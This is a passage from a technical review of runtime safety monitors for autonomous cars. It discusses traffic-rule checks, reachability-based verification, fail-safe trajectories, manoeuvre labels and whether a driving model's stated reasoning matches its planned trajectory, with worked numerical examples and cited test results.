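The check misses an overtaking manoeuvre that is split between two plans. The first plan moves the car into the right lane, which is legal. The next plan starts to the right of the other vehicle, passes it and moves back, which also counts as legal because the sequence doesn't begin with "behind". Esterle and colleagues suggest including past states to fix this. Their categories are also coarse, since "right of" can describe a car level with the other vehicle or 30 metres ahead of it.

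In one design, the trajectory planner has to stay within the space set aside for the approved manoeuvre, so the approval also covers the trajectory. If a planner announces a manoeuvre without being held to it, the monitor must also check that the trajectory matches the announcement.

A scene graph holds the same kind of information in a more general form, with road users as nodes and relations such as "behind" as links. Manas and colleagues describe a perception method that builds separate graphs for pedestrians, vehicles and the whole scene. On one dataset, the method improved accuracy by 14.7 percent over an older type of neural network. A monitor could check traffic rules against such a graph, but one wrong link, such as one placing a cyclist in the wrong lane, could change the result.

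### Rules with exceptions

A car that strictly obeyed a ban on crossing solid lines would get stuck behind a broken-down van. Manas and colleagues describe two remedies. One adds layers of exceptions to each rule, so that a car may cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle if it does so cautiously. The other is a rulebook that ranks the rules, so that a plan may break a lower-ranked rule, such as staying in the centre of the lane, when necessary to obey a higher-ranked one, such as avoiding a collision.

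Both remedies require the monitor to recognize when an exception applies. It has to distinguish a broken-down van from one waiting at a junction, and "with caution" needs a numerical definition. Esterle and colleagues leave the recognition of exceptions to a separate module that reports whether traffic is congested. If that module wrongly reports congestion, the monitor will not apply the ban on overtaking on the right when it should.

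Another option is to give the monitor only rules with few exceptions. Mehmed (2020), in *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems*, proposes Safe Driving Envelope Verification, which tests whether a trajectory hits an obstacle or goes off the edge of the road. This avoids most disputes about what the law means. However, like any collision test, it would pass the undeclared lane change into an empty lane described earlier. It seems sensible for the monitor to veto trajectories that would cause a collision or exceed physical limits, and to issue a warning or request a new plan when a trajectory breaks a rule that has many exceptions.

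### Three tests for every plan

Online verification means testing each new plan while the car drives. A complete test checks whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, whether it could hit anyone, and whether it would still have a safe way out afterwards.

**Feasibility.** A car's steering limits how tightly it can turn, but at motorway speed friction is usually the tighter limit. The tyres have to share their grip between cornering and braking. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the two accelerations and require, at every point on the trajectory,

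√(*a*² + (*v*²*κ*)²) ≤ *μg*

where *a* is the acceleration or braking along the path, *v* the speed, *κ* the curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn), *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a plan takes a slip road with a radius of 100 metres at 25 m/s while braking at 5 m/s². Cornering alone needs 6.25 m/s², and the two together need 8.0 m/s². With a friction coefficient of 0.8 the tyres can supply 7.85 m/s², so the plan fails, although it would pass if the monitor tested cornering and braking separately.

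The simplest collision check predicts one path for each road user and looks for overlaps with the planned trajectory, so its accuracy depends on those predictions. Reachability analysis instead computes every position that a road user could occupy. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) accept a plan only if the space the car might occupy never overlaps the space that others might occupy at the same time. They demonstrated the method in test drives with an automated vehicle.

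Pek, Koschi and Althoff keep these sets smaller in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* by initially assuming that other road users obey traffic rules. For example, they assume that cars do not reverse in their lane or enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks a rule, the framework drops that assumption for that road user. It also enlarges the space around the monitored car to allow for sensor noise, disturbances and errors in following the path.

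The sets still grow quickly. In their examples, a vehicle may speed up or slow down at up to 8 m/s². After one second, a car that started at 20 m/s has travelled between 16 and 24 metres. After four seconds, the range is from 25 metres, if it braked to a stop, to 144 metres, if it accelerated without a speed cap. A test that required a long plan to avoid all of this space would reject most overtaking manoeuvres.

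Pek and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying only the first part of the planner's trajectory. Their framework attaches a fail-safe trajectory to it, which branches off and brings the car to a safe state, and tests the combination. If the combination passes, the car drives the first part and stores the fail-safe trajectory. In the next cycle, the framework tries to verify a new combination. If it can't, the car follows the stored trajectory, which is still valid because the earlier test allowed for everything other road users might do.

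If the faster car in the earlier example stays in its lane, the complete lane change in front of it would fail the test. The first moments of the manoeuvre can pass, because the autonomous car is still in its own lane and can steer back to the centre, so it starts to move left. As it nears the line, the framework can no longer find a new escape path, and the car follows the stored one back into its lane.

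The stored trajectory depends on the assumptions the framework used to verify it. If another driver later breaks a traffic rule, the framework will widen its prediction, but too late for the trajectory it has already stored. Predicting violations could help. Manas and colleagues describe how Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to recognize when a driver is likely to break a rule soon.

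How hard the fail-safe trajectory brakes also affects how often the car has to use it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise with comfort. Stopping from 25 m/s takes 6.3 seconds at that rate, compared with 3.1 seconds at 8 m/s². The prediction has to extend until the car is safe, so gentler braking leads to larger predicted sets and more rejected plans.

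A fail-safe trajectory can end with the car still moving. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions from a language model, accepts any end state that the car can keep safe indefinitely. On a motorway, this could mean handing over to a provably correct adaptive cruise controller. *SanDRA* also tests actions before a trajectory exists. It computes the states the car could reach while performing an action and obeying the traffic rules, and checks the candidate actions in turn until it verifies one as safe.

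Pek and colleagues tested their framework in one motorway scenario and one urban scenario. On the motorway, a car in the next lane might cut in, and the fail-safe trajectory moved onto the hard shoulder. In the urban scenario, a pedestrian crossed against a red light, and the car avoided a collision. A complete cycle took 16 milliseconds in the motorway scenario and 14 in the urban one on an ordinary 1.4 GHz processor, including one millisecond for the final overlap test.

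In a later and much harsher test, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues replayed critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic and used a planner that ignored all other road users (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). The car still executed only safe trajectories, which is good evidence that the method's safety doesn't depend on the planner. The test is less informative about comfort and delay. The main support for the method on those points is Althoff's statement, in a 2020 press release from his university, TUM in Munich, that simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

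### The Munich Supervisor

Stahl and colleagues, also in Munich, developed a monitor called the Supervisor and tried it on the planner of an autonomous race car. To decide what to check, they listed every interface between the car and its surroundings and asked how a fault at each one could endanger the car. This gave six criteria for a safe trajectory:

- The car has perceived all objects correctly.
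- The car does not cause a collision.
- The trajectory matches the car's actual position.
- The tyres have enough grip.
- The car can turn, accelerate and brake as planned.
- The trajectory obeys the applicable rules.

The method makes omissions less likely, but Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee a complete list.

In each cycle, the planner supplies a driving trajectory and an emergency trajectory that ends in a stop, and the Supervisor checks both. If either fails, the car executes the emergency trajectory from the previous cycle. Both must pass because the car would otherwise enter the next cycle without a verified emergency trajectory for that cycle to fall back on. Because the planner supplies the emergency trajectory, the Supervisor is simpler than the framework by Pek and colleagues, which creates its own fail-safe trajectories. But a planner with a poor emergency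 routine will cause interventions even when its driving trajectories are fine.

The Supervisor uses the RSS distances to check for collisions with moving vehicles. In one test, another car overtook the monitored car and cut in. The distances fell below the minimum twice, and the Supervisor raised an alarm only the second time. It was right not to raise one the first time, because the monitored car was slightly ahead and the race rules made the car behind responsible.

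The Supervisor classified all 32 simulated critical scenarios correctly, but the definition of "correct" was generous. The Supervisor was allowed to raise an alarm once the other vehicle came within the monitored car's full braking distance. It had to raise one before full braking could no longer prevent a collision, assuming that the other vehicle kept its speed. Between these two points, it was counted as correct whether or not it raised an alarm.

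When a car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² approaches another travelling at 15 m/s, the two points are 52.1 and 8.3 metres from the other car. Alarms at 50 metres and at 9 metres would count as equally good in the test, although they come about four seconds apart. The Supervisor also raised no false alarms on recordings from a real race car, but that car was driving stably and keeping its distance from others.

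A plan can also be correct but late. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) adds a timer to the Supervisor. If no valid trajectory arrives within a set time of the last one, the Supervisor reports a fault, whatever the cause. The paper cites a benchmark of 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car's maximum response time.

The extended Supervisor runs on a separate real-time processor, where a check took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at worst in the main comparison. A fast desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.53. The real-time processor is slower on average but is the better choice for a monitor, because designers can plan around a predictable delay.

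These times don't include a collision check. The prototype tests acceleration, curvature and similar limits, but Moller and colleagues left out reachability analysis because the processor wasn't powerful enough. They also used recorded trajectories and had not yet built a fallback. When they inserted artificial delays, the Supervisor detected them and logged warnings. Message delays between the two computers also varied, and a real car would have to count them towards the time limit.

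### Repairing a plan instead of rejecting it

The designs described so far reject a bad plan. *REDriver*, which Sun and colleagues built for Baidu's open-source driving platform Apollo, changes the plan instead. It computes the robustness of each planned trajectory. If this is at or below a chosen threshold, *REDriver* finds the earliest waypoint where the problem appears and changes the variable that most affects the robustness there. If the change makes the robustness worse, it keeps halving the change until the robustness improves.

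In the red-light example, the robustness first falls below the threshold of 10 at six seconds, when it is 6.15. *REDriver* moves only that waypoint, shifting it back by 7.7 metres, which raises the robustness to 13.85. To follow the repaired plan exactly, the car would have to average 1.7 m/s for two seconds and then 8.3 m/s for the next two, although the planned speeds in this stretch are between 3.9 and 5.4 m/s.

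Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the links between position, speed and other variables because they treat the planner as a black box. Apollo keeps producing new plans, so the effect doesn't accumulate, and the average change in their tests was under one metre. A monitor that repairs plans should still check that each repaired plan is feasible before passing it on.

They tested the method in simulated scenarios in which Apollo was known to break traffic law, with 100 runs per setting. The table shows how many runs obeyed the traffic-light rules at three junctions.

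| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 93 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 88 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 53 | 42 | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo was too cautious. It sometimes stopped at a green light when it had room to go, and the repairs got it moving. A monitor that can only stop the car could not have fixed this. However, making a stopped car enter a junction is dangerous if it stopped for a good reason that the traffic rules don't cover. At the T-junction, the repairs had less effect because traffic was heavy and Apollo often issued a stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory.

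*REDriver* is sensitive to small changes in its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans it changed at the single-direction junction from under 4 percent to over 42 percent. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1. At least some of these result from how the program encodes traffic lights. Green is 1 and red is 2, so a car that lawfully crosses the line on green satisfies the red-light rule by a margin of 1, which a threshold of 1.0 treats as a near-violation.

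Across the four groups of traffic laws that the simulator could support, the pass rate rose by 30 to 56 percentage points. These figures come from using the best threshold for each group, in scenarios chosen because Apollo failed in them, so a fixed threshold on unfamiliar roads would probably raise the pass rate by less. The computation took under 2.5 milliseconds per plan on average and under 12 at worst.

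### Wrong object lists

All these checks compare the trajectory with a description of the surroundings, and most of them do not verify that description. Stahl and colleagues assumed correct perception and relied on radio messages between vehicles and infrastructure to supply it. *REDriver* assumes accurate sensor data. The extended Supervisor is designed to receive its list of objects and their predicted movements from the same driving software it monitors.

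The framework by Pek and colleagues allows for measurement errors, so it can handle a lorry whose reported position is off by a metre, but not one that is missing from the list. Even the stored trajectory may stop the car too late or steer it into the missing lorry's path, because the framework planned it using the same list. An object on the list that doesn't exist causes a false alarm and a needless stop.

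Old data can be as harmful as wrong data. Measurements from different sensors can arrive out of order, a problem that Mehmed addresses in the monitor's design. If a monitor treats a measurement as 0.1 seconds newer than it is, a car travelling at 35 m/s will appear 3.5 metres from its true position.

A monitor can allow for objects beyond the range of its sensors by requiring the car to be able to stop within the road it can see. Braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 78 metres, even with no response time. If heavy rain cuts the visible distance to 60 metres, the car has to slow to below 22 m/s. This rule doesn't help when the perception software fails to recognize a lorry in plain view. For that, the monitor needs its own source of detections, which can be crude. A lidar check for anything solid in the planned path can stop the car without identifying the object as a lorry.

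## Using the declared manoeuvre to decide what the car should do next

Some behaviour is a fault only during a particular manoeuvre, so a safety check that ignores the manoeuvre can miss it. Moving half a metre towards the next lane is normal at the start of a lane change but a sign of a fault during lane keeping. To tell the two apart, a monitor can use the planner's manoeuvre label or the instructions the planner received, or it can infer the manoeuvre from the car's motion.

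### Monitoring a car that declares nothing

Engineers often have to monitor a supplier's components without being able to see or alter their internal workings. The doctoral thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015) develops a monitor for such components. The monitor reads the messages they already send over the vehicle's network, without adding code to them. It turns these messages into true-or-false statements and checks whether the statements obey a set of formal rules over time. The thesis applies the monitor to logs from several system tests and replays network logs in real time to show that the monitor can keep up. Monitors of this kind have found violations of several safety requirements in logs from an autonomous research vehicle.

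Turning messages into statements can be difficult. If no message reports that the car is changing lanes, the designer has to approximate this, for example as "the left indicator is on and the car is moving left". That statement is false while the car signals and waits for a gap, but becomes true if a steering fault then makes the car drift left.

Rules can also raise false alarms just after a change of mode. Suppose a rule requires the car's speed to stay within 2 m/s of the cruise control's set speed. If the driver raises the set speed from 25 to 30 m/s, the car breaks the rule at once and needs three seconds to comply again if it accelerates at 1 m/s². The designer could suspend the rule for four seconds after every change, but the monitor would then miss a fault that began and ended in that time. If the system declared "accelerate", the monitor could instead check that the speed was rising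 towards the new value.

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong when a monitor has to guess how a car will perform a manoeuvre. The paper turns parts of the UK Highway Code into database queries that test recorded positions and speeds. One rule requires drivers to make sure the road ahead is sufficiently clear before they overtake. The clear distance needed depends on driving style, because a car that pulls out late and cuts in sharply spends less time in the oncoming lane.

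Harper and colleagues calculated the distance required for three styles. They then simulated a car overtaking a parked vehicle while another car approached, with both cars travelling at 25 mph. The table shows whether the gap at the start of each manoeuvre passed the check.

| Simulated run | Gap to oncoming car | Assuming a relaxed style | Assuming a nominal style | Assuming an aggressive style |
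|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car followed roughly the nominal style in every run, so a monitor that assumed this style would have judged all three correctly. A monitor that assumed a relaxed style would have raised a false alarm in the safe run, and one that assumed an aggressive style, which needs only 40.02 metres, would have missed the danger in the run where the cars came within a metre of each other. The same observation can therefore lead to opposite verdicts depending on the assumed style, though three runs along preset paths can't show how often such errors would occur in traffic.

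The label "overtake" would not be enough to determine what the car should do next. The planner would also have to declare the style of overtaking, which Harper and colleagues define by the clearances and steering angles for pulling out and cutting in. A planned trajectory contains all of this information.

### How a label brings the alarm forward

In the motorway example, the car travels at 25 m/s in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Suppose a steering fault makes it drift left at 0.5 m/s from the centre of its lane. If the planner has declared "keep lane" and the monitor allows 0.5 metres on either side of the centre, it raises an alarm after one second. By then the car has travelled 25 metres and is still inside its lane.

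Without a label, the monitor also has to allow for a lane change to the left. The car can then move up to 0.5 metres beyond the centre of the left lane, 4 metres from where it started, before the monitor raises an alarm. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, this takes eight seconds, by which time the car has travelled 200 metres and is entirely in the other lane. A collision check would raise an earlier alarm only if another vehicle were in the way.

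A time limit on lane changes would help a monitor that has no labels. In a typical smooth lane change lasting five seconds, the car takes about 2.2 seconds to move from 0.5 metres left of the old centre to 0.5 metres right of the new one. If the monitor allowed only 2.2 seconds, it would raise an alarm 3.2 seconds after the drift began. The car would by then be almost halfway into the next lane, and slower lane changes would trigger false alarms.

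A label also lets the monitor detect a failure to act. If the planner declares "change lane left" and the car is still in its lane after a set time, the monitor can raise an alarm. Without the label, the car's behaviour would look like ordinary lane keeping. The failure matters to other drivers, who may brake or move over for a car that is signalling.

Labels are less useful when the declared manoeuvre allows a wide range of motion. If the drift happens during a declared lane change, the car takes eight seconds to leave the permitted 4 metres, as it would with no label. The planned trajectory is a better reference than the label in this case. A smooth five-second lane change reaches 1.75 metres after 2.5 seconds, when the drifting car has moved only 1.25 metres, so a check with a tolerance of 0.5 metres would detect the drift at that point. The tolerance has to reflect how closely the controller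 can follow a plan, which engineers can sometimes prove.

### Turning labels into checks

The designer first needs a fixed list of labels and a definition of each that a program can test. *Alpamayo-R1*, for example, lists seven labels for speed and eight for sideways movement. Checking the two groups separately requires 15 definitions, whereas defining every pair would require 56. With separate checks, the monitor still needs a few rules for combinations, such as stopping during a lane change.

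Each definition should state when the manoeuvre can start, what motion it allows, when it ends and how long it may take. The table gives an example for the motorway car. In the table, *d* is the car's distance to the left of the starting lane's centre. A designer would have to adjust the values for a particular car and road.

| Label | Can start when | Allowed motion | Ends when | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
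| Keep lane | The car is within 0.5 m of a lane centre | Up to 0.5 m either side of that centre | Another valid label replaces it | None |
| Change lane left | The car is keeping its lane and the left indicator is on | *d* within 0.5 m of zero for the first second, then from −0.5 m to 4 m | The car has stayed within 0.5 m of the new centre for one second | 8 s |
| Return to lane | A lane change is in progress | Movement back towards *d* = 0, after a short time to respond | The car has stayed within 0.5 m of the old centre for one second | 6 s |

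Harper and colleagues sort checks on driving behaviour into four types that are useful for writing such definitions:

- An **invariant** must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles.
- An **execution condition** must hold at one particular moment, such as having enough clear road when the car first crosses the centre line.
- A **pre-condition** concerns the time before that moment. For example, a car that crosses into an exit lane should already have been signalling for five seconds.
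- A **post-condition** concerns the time after it. A car that starts signalling for an exit should enter the exit lane within a set time.

The pre-condition detects late signals, and the post-condition detects false ones. Checks also have to match the situation. Harper and colleagues point out that a test for smooth braking will always fail when the car needs to accelerate. They choose which checks to apply by type of road, and a manoeuvre label would allow a more precise choice.

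UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering systems, already takes this approach to lane changes that the car makes after the driver switches on the indicator. Law Insider's *Common use of Lane Change Procedure Clause in Contracts* gives the requirements. Lane keeping must be active beforehand and continue until the manoeuvre starts. The car may not begin to move sideways until at least one second after the procedure starts. The indicator must stay on throughout the manoeuvre and go off within half a second of lane keeping resuming.

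In that system, the driver makes the declaration. When a planner makes it instead, the one-second wait is still useful because it lets the monitor check the label before the car acts. But the car can't wait a second before an emergency swerve around debris, so a designer could add an "evade" label that takes effect immediately and expires after two or three seconds. This label permits almost any sideways movement, so the monitor should keep the collision and friction checks running and record each use.

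Some conditions determine whether the monitor should accept a label. *Autoware.Flex* (2024), a version of the Autoware platform that takes instructions from its users, tests each instruction against rules that its developers derived from simulation. It ignores instructions that match no rule or fail a rule's conditions. One example rule forbids lane changes above 70 km/h. This would stop the car in the running example from changing lanes at its normal motorway speed, so such rules need to specify where they apply.

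Time limits keep a permission from lasting indefinitely. *Autoware.Flex* uses a timer to end any departure from standard behaviour, and its developers set cautious values for it by hand. A monitor for manoeuvre labels needs more careful rules for what happens when the timer runs out. If the timer for a lane change runs out when the car is halfway across, switching to the "keep lane" limits would raise an alarm without indicating which lane the car should be in, and the fallback would have to choose one.

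### When the planner abandons a manoeuvre

A manoeuvre that was safe at the start can become unsafe before it ends. Harper and colleagues show this with a video of a human driver who began to overtake because the road seemed clear, but a dip and a slight bend hid an oncoming car. The car came into view about six seconds later, and the driver had to pull back in behind the slower vehicle. The driver should have counted only the visible road as clear.

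To analyse the video, Harper and colleagues gave each vehicle a "danger space", an area in front of it as long as its stopping distance. They tested every frame for overlaps. When the oncoming car appeared, three checks failed at once because each car was inside the other's danger space and the two spaces overlapped. If the car had been visible earlier, the overlap check would have failed first and given more warning.

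The video contained no speed data, so Harper and colleagues assumed both cars were at the 60 mph limit. Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 71 metres at that speed. Two cars 71 metres apart, each driving towards the other at 60 mph, would meet in 1.3 seconds. Since the driver had time to pull back in, the cars were probably slower than this or further apart than the video analysis suggested. The example supports checking throughout a manoeuvre, but it is little evidence of how accurate the checks would be in a self-driving car.

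The monitor needs a label for abandoning a manoeuvre. Without one, the car immediately breaks the lane-keeping limit if the planner changes its declaration from "change lane left" to "keep lane" at *d* = 1.5 m. A "return to lane" label gives the car time to get back but still requires it to move towards its original lane. Returning isn't always the safer choice, because another vehicle may have closed the gap the car left. The monitor should therefore check the return path for collisions, as it would for any other plan.

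### Late, missing and flickering labels

Suppose the car drifts 0.6 metres to the left and the planner then declares "change lane left". If the monitor applies that label to motion that has already happened, it can accept any drift as part of a lane change. The monitor should therefore apply a label only to the motion that follows it. This requires reliable timestamps, because a label that the planner sent on time could still arrive late.

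If a label goes missing during a manoeuvre, the monitor can keep the previous one until its time limit expires. If no manoeuvre is in progress, "keep lane" is a sensible default because it allows the least movement. But if the planner swerves around debris and its "evade" label goes missing, a monitor that assumes "keep lane" could hand control to a fallback that brakes in a straight line towards the debris. A safer monitor would issue a warning when only the label check fails, and intervene if the car's path is also unsafe.

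A planner that produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds may alternate between "keep lane" and "change lane left" when the two are almost equally good. If each new declaration restarts the eight-second timer, the lane change never expires. The monitor could require a label to last for three planning cycles before it permits more movement. This 0.3-second delay fits within the one-second wait before the car moves sideways. The monitor could also keep the original timer running if the same label returns within a few seconds. Repeated switching also justifies a warning, since other drivers may see the indicator going on and off.

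The monitor's results can flicker too. In the overtaking video, light rain and the small image of the oncoming car made the failed checks pass again for a few frames. If the monitor cancelled its alarm then, it could return control to the planner while the oncoming car was still there. Holding the alarm for a minimum time avoids this, but it also prolongs false alarms.

### Comparing the car with its instructions

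A monitor can also compare the car's behaviour with the planner's instructions, such as a route, a command to turn left at the next junction or a list of places to avoid. This can reveal errors that a label check would miss. For example, if the instruction is to take the next exit but the planner declares "keep lane" and the car drives past it, the label check finds no error because the label matches the motion.

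*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests this idea in a simple motorway simulator. Each mission specifies checkpoints to visit, zones to avoid, a destination and a fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri inserted faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter forbidden zones or waste too much fuel. They ran each monitor on 108 trips. The table shows the average results for four of the six systems they compared.

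| System | Missions completed | Detection rate for impossible missions | Fallback activations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks the current state of the mission | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts the future state of the mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about the mission. A monitor that checked the mission's current state detected many faults and activated the fallback far more often, but it didn't increase the completion rate. It often intervened after the chance of completing the mission had fallen. The predictive monitor acted earlier and took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

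Even with the predictive monitor, more than a quarter of the missions failed, and the faults were of kinds its designers had in mind. The results support giving the monitor its own copy of the mission, but they don't show how it would handle an ambiguous instruction or a road closure that requires a new route. If a road were closed, a monitor with an outdated copy could reject a sensible detour.

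In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a trajectory with a navigation command. They mainly aim to improve the text input of a language-based driving model by linking commands to hazards in sentences such as "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian". They also added a monitor to see how it would work alongside the improved text.

The monitor measures the angle from the car's current heading to the last point of the planned trajectory. If the command is to turn left, this point must be more than 20 degrees to the left. The check runs only before the car enters the junction, because the car's heading changes during the turn and a correct trajectory can then appear to go straight ahead, causing a false alarm. The check might also work during the turn if the monitor measured the angle from a fixed direction, such as that of the road before the junction.

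A second check detects when the car is stuck. If the driving model applies the throttle but the car doesn't exceed 0.1 m/s within about 1.5 seconds, the monitor hands control to a rule-based driver for at least one second. That driver has access to the simulator's map and the exact positions of all road users, which no fallback in a real car would have.

Neither check raised an alarm across 96 simulated routes. Either the model made no such errors or the checks missed them, and the logs don't show which. The result is also hard to reconcile with the published rule. In one example input, the command to turn left arrives 20 metres before the junction, where a trajectory that is still straight would break the rule even if the car was about to turn correctly. The implemented check may have been less strict than the formula, or the commands in the tests may have arrived later. Deliberately inserting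 wrong turns would have shown whether the monitor could detect them.

The monitor still affected the driving. For one version of the model, adding it to the improved text lowered the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74. This score combines route completion with penalties for violations. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a part of the monitor that limited steering to 80 percent and throttle to 90 percent even when there was no alarm. The improved text led the model to steer more sharply around hazards, and the limit cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but none of the ten configurations they compared kept the monitor and removed the limits. Designers should test a monitor with its alarms disabled to see whether it changes the driving in other ways.

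A simpler monitor, which braked whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds, did more harm. It lowered the score of the same model, run without the improved text, from 32.49 to 22.02. The car kept stopping for false alarms until it ran out of time. The direction monitor looks better largely because it never intervened.

Instructions can also include traffic rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a program that gives the driving system "must" and "should" directives. The paper suggests that a monitor could detect behaviour that conflicts with these directives and then record it, report it or advise the vehicle's controller. Since the driving system may ignore a "should" directive for a good reason, the monitor would need to receive that reason to judge whether the exception was justified.

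### Inferring the manoeuvre from motion

An observer can try to work out the manoeuvre without a label or a copy of the instructions. The simplest method is to extend the vehicle's recent motion into the future. The slides for *Predictive Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describe a version that estimates how a vehicle is being controlled, predicts a range of future positions and calculates the probability that the vehicle will enter an unsafe area. They show predictions four and six seconds ahead for a drone, using data from 45 minutes of flight. Extending recent motion works less well when the vehicle is about to do something different.

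Sankaranarayanan, in *Predictive Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, adds hypotheses about intent, each written as a pattern of behaviour in temporal logic, such as "eventually reach the left lane and always avoid the hard shoulder". The method assumes that an agent usually chooses actions that serve its goal but sometimes deviates ("noisy rationality"). It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis after every observation.

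For the motorway car, suppose the initial probability of a lane change is 5 percent and that of lane keeping is 95 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The observer measures the sideways motion every half-second, and each measurement is four times as likely during a lane change as during lane keeping. Each one therefore multiplies the odds by four:

| Time | Odds of a lane change | Probability of a lane change |
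|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 0.5 s | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 1.0 s | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 1.5 s | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| 2.0 s | 256 to 19 | 93% |

This calculation treats the measurements as independent. Successive measurements of a drifting car usually share errors, so the true probability would rise more slowly.

Inferring the manoeuvre from a vehicle's motion works well for other road users, who don't send manoeuvre labels to the monitor. It is less suitable as the only reference for the monitored car. If a steering fault makes the car drift, the estimated probability of a lane change rises, and a monitor that relies on this estimate will permit more sideways movement. Adding "steering fault" as a third hypothesis helps only if a faulty car moves differently from one that is changing lanes slowly.

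Inferring the manoeuvre is more useful when the planner has also declared one. If the planner has declared "keep lane" and the observer estimates a 93 percent probability of a lane change, the disagreement is a reason to raise an alarm. In this example, however, checking the distance from the lane centre is much simpler and detects the drift a second earlier. Inference is more likely to help with manoeuvres that have no simple boundary to check, such as giving way at a junction.

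### Rules about what the car has perceived

Some driving rules concern what a driver looks at or thinks about. The Highway Code tells drivers who are about to overtake to use their mirrors, signal and "take a quick sideways glance if necessary into the blind spot area". Position and speed can't show whether a car has done this. Harper and colleagues conclude that the car would have to declare what it perceived and how it reached its decision. They didn't write checks for such rules because cars had no standard way to communicate this information.

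A self-driving car's sensors may cover the blind spot continuously, so the rule needs a different form. It could require the planner to use a recent measurement of the area before deciding to change lanes. The planner could declare the time of that measurement, the nearest vehicle it found there and the time of its decision. The monitor could then check that the measurement came before the decision by no more than, for example, 0.2 seconds.

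The monitor can also compare the declaration with its own measurements. In the earlier lane-change example, a faster car is 30 metres behind in the left lane. If the planner declares that the lane is clear for 100 metres behind and a separate radar detects the car, the monitor can raise an alarm before the lane change begins. Without a separate sensor, the monitor can confirm that the planner received recent data, but not that the planner's perception interpreted it correctly.

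For some rules, the monitor can test the result instead of the declared intent. The Highway Code warns drivers not to assume that they can follow another vehicle that is overtaking, because there may be room for only one. Sensors can't detect that assumption, but the monitor can calculate whether the gap is large enough for the second car. Testing the result is better where possible because it doesn't depend on an accurate declaration. Where a declaration is necessary, fixed fields such as times and distances are easier to check than free text.

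## Checking a driving model's stated reasoning against its trajectory

When a driving model's declared intent is free text, a monitor has to interpret the text before checking it against the trajectory. Yu and colleagues built several monitors for this task and compared them on the same plans. They also examined how often the statements were wrong, because a trajectory can match a mistaken statement.

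### How often the stated reasoning was usable

Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to the model described in *Alpamayo-R1*. Like its predecessor, it plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and by default it uses 0.4 seconds of images from four cameras (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*, 2026). The model drove in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, through 3D scenes reconstructed from recordings of real drives. Yu and colleagues picked scenes to cover as many road types, manoeuvres and reasons as possible, so their error rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

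Annotators judged each statement from the camera images and video, without using the trajectory. A usable statement had to meet three criteria:

- **Grounding:** every claim about the scene that justifies the manoeuvre is accurate and has support in the images. "Stop because the light is red" requires a visibly red light.
- **Safety:** the proposed manoeuvre is safe in the actual scene.
- **Coherence:** the claims plausibly justify the manoeuvre. Moving into a merging vehicle's lane, for example, doesn't follow from the aim of yielding to it.

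One hundred statements met all three criteria. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent. Six of the 50 failed two criteria. In one case, the stated reason for keeping distance was a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, the proposed manoeuvre was to "nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" when a car was coming the other way.

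The failures were concentrated in certain manoeuvres. A statement can appear in two rows of this table because it can include one decision about speed and another about sideways movement.

| Decision in the statement | Usable statements |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
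| Change lane | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

This pattern is a problem for a monitor that uses declarations to decide how much movement to allow. The "keep lane" statements, which tighten the limits, were usually sound, but 26 of the 42 "change lane" statements, which loosen them, were unusable.

Yu and colleagues relied on people to screen out bad statements, but a monitor in a car would have to do this automatically. One annotator labelled most of the collection. A second independently labelled ten pairs and agreed with the first on whether the statement was usable in nine of them. On a later set of hazardous scenes, the two agreed on only 13 of 19.

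### Three ways to compare text with a trajectory

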